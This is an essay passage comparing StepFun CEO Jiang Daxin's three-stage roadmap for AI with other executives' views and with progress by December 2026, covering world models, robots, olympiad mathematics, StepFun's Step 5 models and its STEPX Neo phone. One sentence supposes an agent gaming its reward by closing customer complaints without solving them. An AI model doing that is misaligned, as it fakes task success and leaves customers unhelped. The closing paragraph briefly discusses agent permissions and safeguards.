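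Jiang returned to the longer term at the Bund Summit in Shanghai on September 12, where he predicted three trends for agents (TMTPost, *StepAI CEO Predicts Three Major Trends for AI Agents' Future*, 2025). Agents would work for longer without human help, move from the digital world into the physical one, and go from learning from experience to "self-evolution", his answer to the limits and bias of human data.

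The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, had made a similar case at the opening of the same event. China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) reports his view that AI is reaching the limits of human data and will have to keep learning. Sutton uses "experience" to mean what a system learns from its own actions, whereas the English reports of Jiang's talk use it to mean what people have already recorded. Sutton's era of experience is therefore roughly Jiang's self-evolution.

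Jiang's argument is strong against imitation but weaker against human data in general. Kepler found his laws in Tycho's records without running experiments or making many new observations, so human records can contain laws that no human has noticed. Learning from the environment doesn't remove bias, because people usually choose the environment and the reward. For example, an agent rewarded for closing customer complaints quickly may learn to close them without solving the customers' problems.

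### Wu Yongming's stages

Later that month, Alibaba's Wu Yongming presented his own three stages at the Apsara conference, where Jiang had described his a year earlier. Wu regarded AGI as certain to arrive but only a starting point. Li's *阿里吴泳铭勾勒ASI演进路线 全栈自研卡位全球竞争* (2025) gives Wu's reasoning for each stage.

In "emergence of intelligence" (智能涌现), models learn from recorded human knowledge and develop general abilities, including reasoning. In "autonomous action" (自主行动), where Wu placed the industry in 2025, models use tools and write programs to complete tasks. In "self-iteration" (自我迭代), they take raw data directly from the physical world and improve their own design.

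Wu's example for the last stage was car design. AI currently depends on second-hand data about cars that people have already condensed, and he expected it to do better than any human brainstorming session if it could use all the raw data. Li's Chinese text describes this condensing as 归纳, the word Jiang uses for inducing. In Wu's account, people still do that work for AI, which needs access to the original observations behind their conclusions. Jiang had made a similar complaint about human data two weeks earlier.

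In the last stage, Wu wants AI to redesign itself, while Jiang wants it to find the laws of the world. A system could discover a new law of physics without changing its architecture, or make itself more efficient without learning anything new about nature. The self-evolution in Jiang's September talk resembles Wu's last stage, but it fits better under exploring, Jiang's second stage, because it comes from interacting with an environment.

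The placement of reasoning varies even more. Wu includes it in his first stage, and Li cites a perfect score by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max on a mathematics competition test as a sign of that stage's maturity. In Jiang's roadmap, the same kind of ability was an example of the third stage in 2024 and, if the inferred pairing is correct, part of the second by May 2025.

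## How the stages compare with what AI and StepFun had done by December 2026

Jiang is not known to have restated the three stages in 2026. At WAIC that July, StepFun's chairman, Yin Qi, spoke at the opening about agents, and its technology chief, Zhu Yibo, spoke about speed. Jiang's only known public statement that year, on September 16, was about finance. Jiemian's *阶跃星辰姜大昕：金融垂类大模型正从单点应用走向金融AI基础设施共建* (2026) reports that he talked about engineers who turn a client's business processes into working systems, and about selling software as a finished service. In March 2024, according to Huxiu, he had said that StepFun would avoid the traditional business of customizing models for companies and concentrate on consumers.

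The stages did reappear that summer, in a profile of Zhu. *阶跃星辰朱亦博：Agent时代，让用户在屏幕前等半分钟是灾难* (节点AI, 2026) describes them as a picture of AI's development that StepFun's core team worked out early on. In this version, models in the simulating stage learn to imitate human speech from huge amounts of data, which produced the first chatbots. Reinforcement learning drives the exploring stage, in which models reason, reflect and act as agents that write code, make complex plans and operate robots. In the inducing stage, AI goes beyond existing human knowledge and finds new scientific laws by itself.

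The profile does not attribute this version to Jiang, so it is weak evidence of how he would describe the stages now. But it matches the pairing inferred from his 2025 briefing, with reinforcement learning under exploring and scientific discovery under inducing. The core team's apparent foresight may be partly hindsight, because the profile puts reasoning in the second stage, while in September 2024 Jiang was still using o1 as his example of the third.

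### Simulating: short scenes and long ones

By 2026, robots were using world models for practical tasks. In June, Huanqiu described a humanoid robot that pulled a black plastic bag off a hook, opened it and fitted it into a bin at a Beijing conference. The task is hard because even a slight draft changes the bag's shape, and cameras have trouble making out black plastic. A technician said that robots with an older type of model, which turns images and instructions into actions, could also do it but sometimes needed several grabs. The world model first predicts the results of a few different grasps. These robots still could not change a duvet cover.

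Longer predictions go wrong. An Bo, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University, told Huanqiu that short generated scenes look realistic, but that errors snowball as the model continues them, until the picture blurs, objects vanish or the physics breaks down. A simple calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose each new frame adds an error ε and multiplies the existing error by L. After n frames, the total error is

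eₙ = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1).

In an invented example with ε = 1 mm, L = 1.1 and ten frames a second, the predicted position of a falling ball is off by 16 mm after one second and about 138 metres after ten. The error grows exponentially for any L above 1. A robot can limit it by replacing the prediction with a fresh observation after each movement. This is probably one reason why a model that can't sustain a long video can still help a robot fit a bin bag.

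Fei-Fei Li divides world models into renderers, simulators and planners, which helps to locate the gap. In the essay that TMTPost republished, she calls renderers the most mature commercially and simulators the most important. She also sees the hardest problems in simulators, partly because three-dimensional data with explicit geometry and materials is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video. Li has a commercial interest in the distinction because her company, World Labs, makes a model that outputs geometry as well as pictures.

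Li counts Google's Genie 3, which generates a scene in real time as the user moves through it, as a renderer, and says that nobody can trust renderers to train a robot. But according to An, the self-driving company Waymo adapted Genie 3 in February 2026 for a very similar purpose. Waymo uses it to generate rare scenes, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, to train its driving system. Waymo may have added the structure that Li finds missing, or avoiding an elephant with a car may need less exact physics than picking up a cup with a hand.

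Li expects the three kinds of world model to merge. In her example, a model that understands how a cup sits on a table should be able to draw it from any angle, predict what happens when someone pushes it, and plan how a hand could pick it up. This is much like the world model Jiang hoped for in 2024. But Li warns that optimizing for beautiful pictures can sacrifice the precision a robot needs, so one model may not do both jobs equally well.

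### Exploring: robots and software

Li also wrote that almost all the impressive robot demonstrations took place in tightly controlled laboratories, with few kinds of objects and short tasks. Her criticism applies to the robots in Beijing too. Huanqiu's reporter watched one clear away the remains of a crayfish dinner. It put the shells in a takeaway box and the box in a bag, then wiped the table. But this was at a conference, and the exhibitors had presumably chosen the objects.

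Longer tasks are harder partly because small failure rates compound. If a robot got each step of a job right 96% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44).

Clearing a table also falls short of exploring in Jiang's full sense, which includes learning from the results, because a robot could do it repeatedly without improving. Better evidence would be a robot whose success rate on an unfamiliar task rises with practice, without new human demonstrations.

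Agents that work on computers are further along. Yin said at WAIC that AI had gone from simple tasks lasting seconds to working alone for tens of hours, according to 财联社's *阶跃星辰董事长印奇* (2026), but he still placed the industry at the foot of the AGI mountain. Software suits exploration because a program often runs or fails within seconds, and a failed attempt usually does little harm. The second stage was well advanced by December 2026 if writing code counts as exploring the world, as it does in 节点AI's version. If exploring requires a body, the evidence is still mostly demonstrations by humanoid robots.

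### Inducing: proofs and laws

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Solving Olympiad problems takes the kind of slow reasoning that Jiang had placed in the third stage, although it isn't discovery, since the people who set the problems already know the answers.

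These results don't fit well with the order of Jiang's stages. Eleven months later, the robots in Beijing still couldn't change a duvet cover, which most people can do. On a simple reading of the 2024 roadmap, mathematical reasoning of this kind should have come last, but it advanced quickly while world models and robots lagged.

The best reply on Jiang's behalf is that none of this is induction. A proof works out what follows from axioms, which is deduction. If the premises are true and the steps are valid, the conclusion must be true as well, and no later observation can overturn it. A law that someone infers from observations never becomes that secure. For two candidate laws A and B and data D,

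P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

Until someone tries a longer drop, the first ratio on the right is 1 for the law of the falling ball and its rival formula, so the data don't change the odds between them.

This difference probably also explains why AI advanced first in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can train a model on a huge number of problems. Testing a proposed law of nature may take a telescope or a year in a laboratory. Progress seems to have depended more on how easily someone could check an answer than on the order of Jiang's stages.

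The reply is sound, but it excludes o1, Jiang's own first example of the third stage. It also preserves the order of the stages only by leaving it untested, because if no system has reached the last stage, nobody can yet say whether the other two have to come first. Mathematicians do use induction when they notice a pattern in examples and conjecture that it always holds. Some olympiad problems require this too, but the marks are mainly for the proof.

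An older and much smaller project is a clear case of induction in the strict sense. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of data about the motions of the Sun, the planets and their large moons. Once it could predict those motions, a second program searched for a simple formula for the forces the network had learned, and found Newton's law of gravitation. The method also inferred the masses of the bodies. However, the researchers had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion, and they knew what the answer should be.

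In Jiang's terms, that system went from simulating to inducing without exploring. The Tsinghua system that plays ARC-AGI-3 explores before it states a rule, but people invented the rules of those games. None of these results passes a stricter test, which would be for an AI system to find a new law of nature in observations and then confirm it with further observations.

### StepFun's models of 2026

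StepFun's models that year served mainly the exploring stage, and mostly on a screen. On May 29 it released Step 3.7 Flash, which DoNews's *为什么阶跃星辰获得了第二次机会* (2026) describes as having nearly 200 billion parameters, about 11 billion of them active for each token. The model reads app screens, charts and documents directly, so an agent can use it to operate what it sees on a screen. 光子星球's *转型、上车、补票，阶跃赶上末班车* (2026) gives the model's speed as 409 tokens a second.

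Zhu explained at WAIC that 20 tokens a second is enough for a chatbot, because people can't read much faster, but that speed matters for an agent because its user wants only the result. If a task takes 50 steps of 400 tokens each, generating them takes nearly 17 minutes at 20 tokens a second and about 49 seconds at 409. A faster agent can also make more attempts in the same time, which is useful for exploring even when no one is waiting.

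金融界's *上海阶跃星辰发布新一代旗舰基座模型，该模型跻身AA综合智能指数全球开源模型前三* (2026) reports that the flagship Step 5 Preview, released on September 20, has 600 billion parameters with 27 billion active, accepts text and images, and can take in a million tokens at once. StepFun released the finished Step 5 on December 1 with the same architecture and size. It is larger than Step 3 but well short of the trillion parameters that Jiang had called the threshold for AGI.

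Step 5 scored 40 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, according to 甲子光年's *阶跃下一代基模已完成预训练，张祥雨解答Step 5高效率背后技术思考* (2026). It ranked third among Chinese models, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and Qwen4-Max at 43. Its score was 11 points higher than the Preview's, which implies that the Preview scored 29. 金融界 had reported a score of 44 for the Preview in September, so Artificial Analysis presumably changed the index in between, and the 44 and the 40 are not comparable.

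Efficiency improved just as much, with Step 5 using 53% fewer output tokens per task than the Preview and costing 36% less per task. In July 2025 Jiang had doubted that better performance meant greater value, and these figures are more relevant to that concern than to his roadmap. Cheap, long-running agents do help with exploring, at least in software, but none of the reported results amount to inducing.

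In one of StepFun's demonstrations, Step 5 produced a set of school materials on the Earth's movements, with an interactive 3D model, ten slides and a task for after class. 甲子光年 credits Step 5 with staying consistent when a job has a clear internal logic, such as formulas or cause and effect. This job required the model to apply laws that astronomers had found long ago, rather than to find new ones.

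The reports on Step 3.7 Flash and Step 5 don't mention image and video generation, the other half of Jiang's unified model. Huxiu reports that Nan Duan, who was initially in charge of StepFun's video-generation model, left in June 2025 with several core members of the video team. However, 节点AI reports that StepFun still believes people interact most naturally through sight and speech, and rejects the view that text and code are enough for agents.

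### A new chairman and a phone

Yin, a co-founder of the image-recognition company Megvii, became chairman in January 2026 and took charge of strategy, fundraising and the device business. In under half a year StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan and then nearly $2.5 billion more, and it prepared to list in Hong Kong. Huxiu describes Jiang's roadmap for the company as so clear that it is almost academic, and says that under Yin the emphasis moved from the technical route to building a business that could sustain itself. But Jiang was partly responsible for the shift. 光子星球 reports that he had already chosen cars, phones, robots and connected devices as StepFun's main markets after its consumer apps struggled.

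The most visible result is StepFun's phone, the STEPX Neo, which it unveiled on July 13, four days before WAIC opened, and launched in October at 3,999 yuan. The phone's agent, Amoo, can book travel or use local services through partners such as Ctrip, Alipay, Didi and Meituan. StepFun's models were already in more than 42 million phones from other manufacturers, but it had to agree with each manufacturer on what the models could do. Huxiu's *阶跃星辰怎么会这么完美？* (2026) describes the phone as necessary for StepFun's survival, because those manufacturers could replace its models at any time.

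The phone fits the exploring stage, even though its purpose is commercial. StepFun argues that a model company without its own devices can't get data on how agents carry out real tasks, and so can't keep improving them. In 2024, it similarly expected consumer apps to supply data for better models, but entertainment chats from its role-playing app, 冒泡鸭 ("Bubbling Duck"), did little for the models' general abilities. Data from a phone agent could be more useful, because reinforcement learning needs clear outcomes, such as whether a booking went through. But the phone would have to sell well first, and an agent that only books trips will provide data on only a small part of the world.

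In his known statements on the roadmap, Jiang does not discuss safety or control, although the self-learning agents he foresees would raise both questions. Others at StepFun have addressed the risks of agents. 郑 (2026) reports in *直击WAIC* that Yin asked whom an agent acts for, who answers for the consequences, and how to keep its permissions under control and its actions traceable. The phone includes some safeguards: a protected area of the processor for sensitive operations, a record of each step the agent takes, permissions that end after use, and a button to undo mistakes. These suit an agent that handles tasks such as hotel bookings, but an undo button is less help with a robot's physical mistakes, such as dropping a glass.
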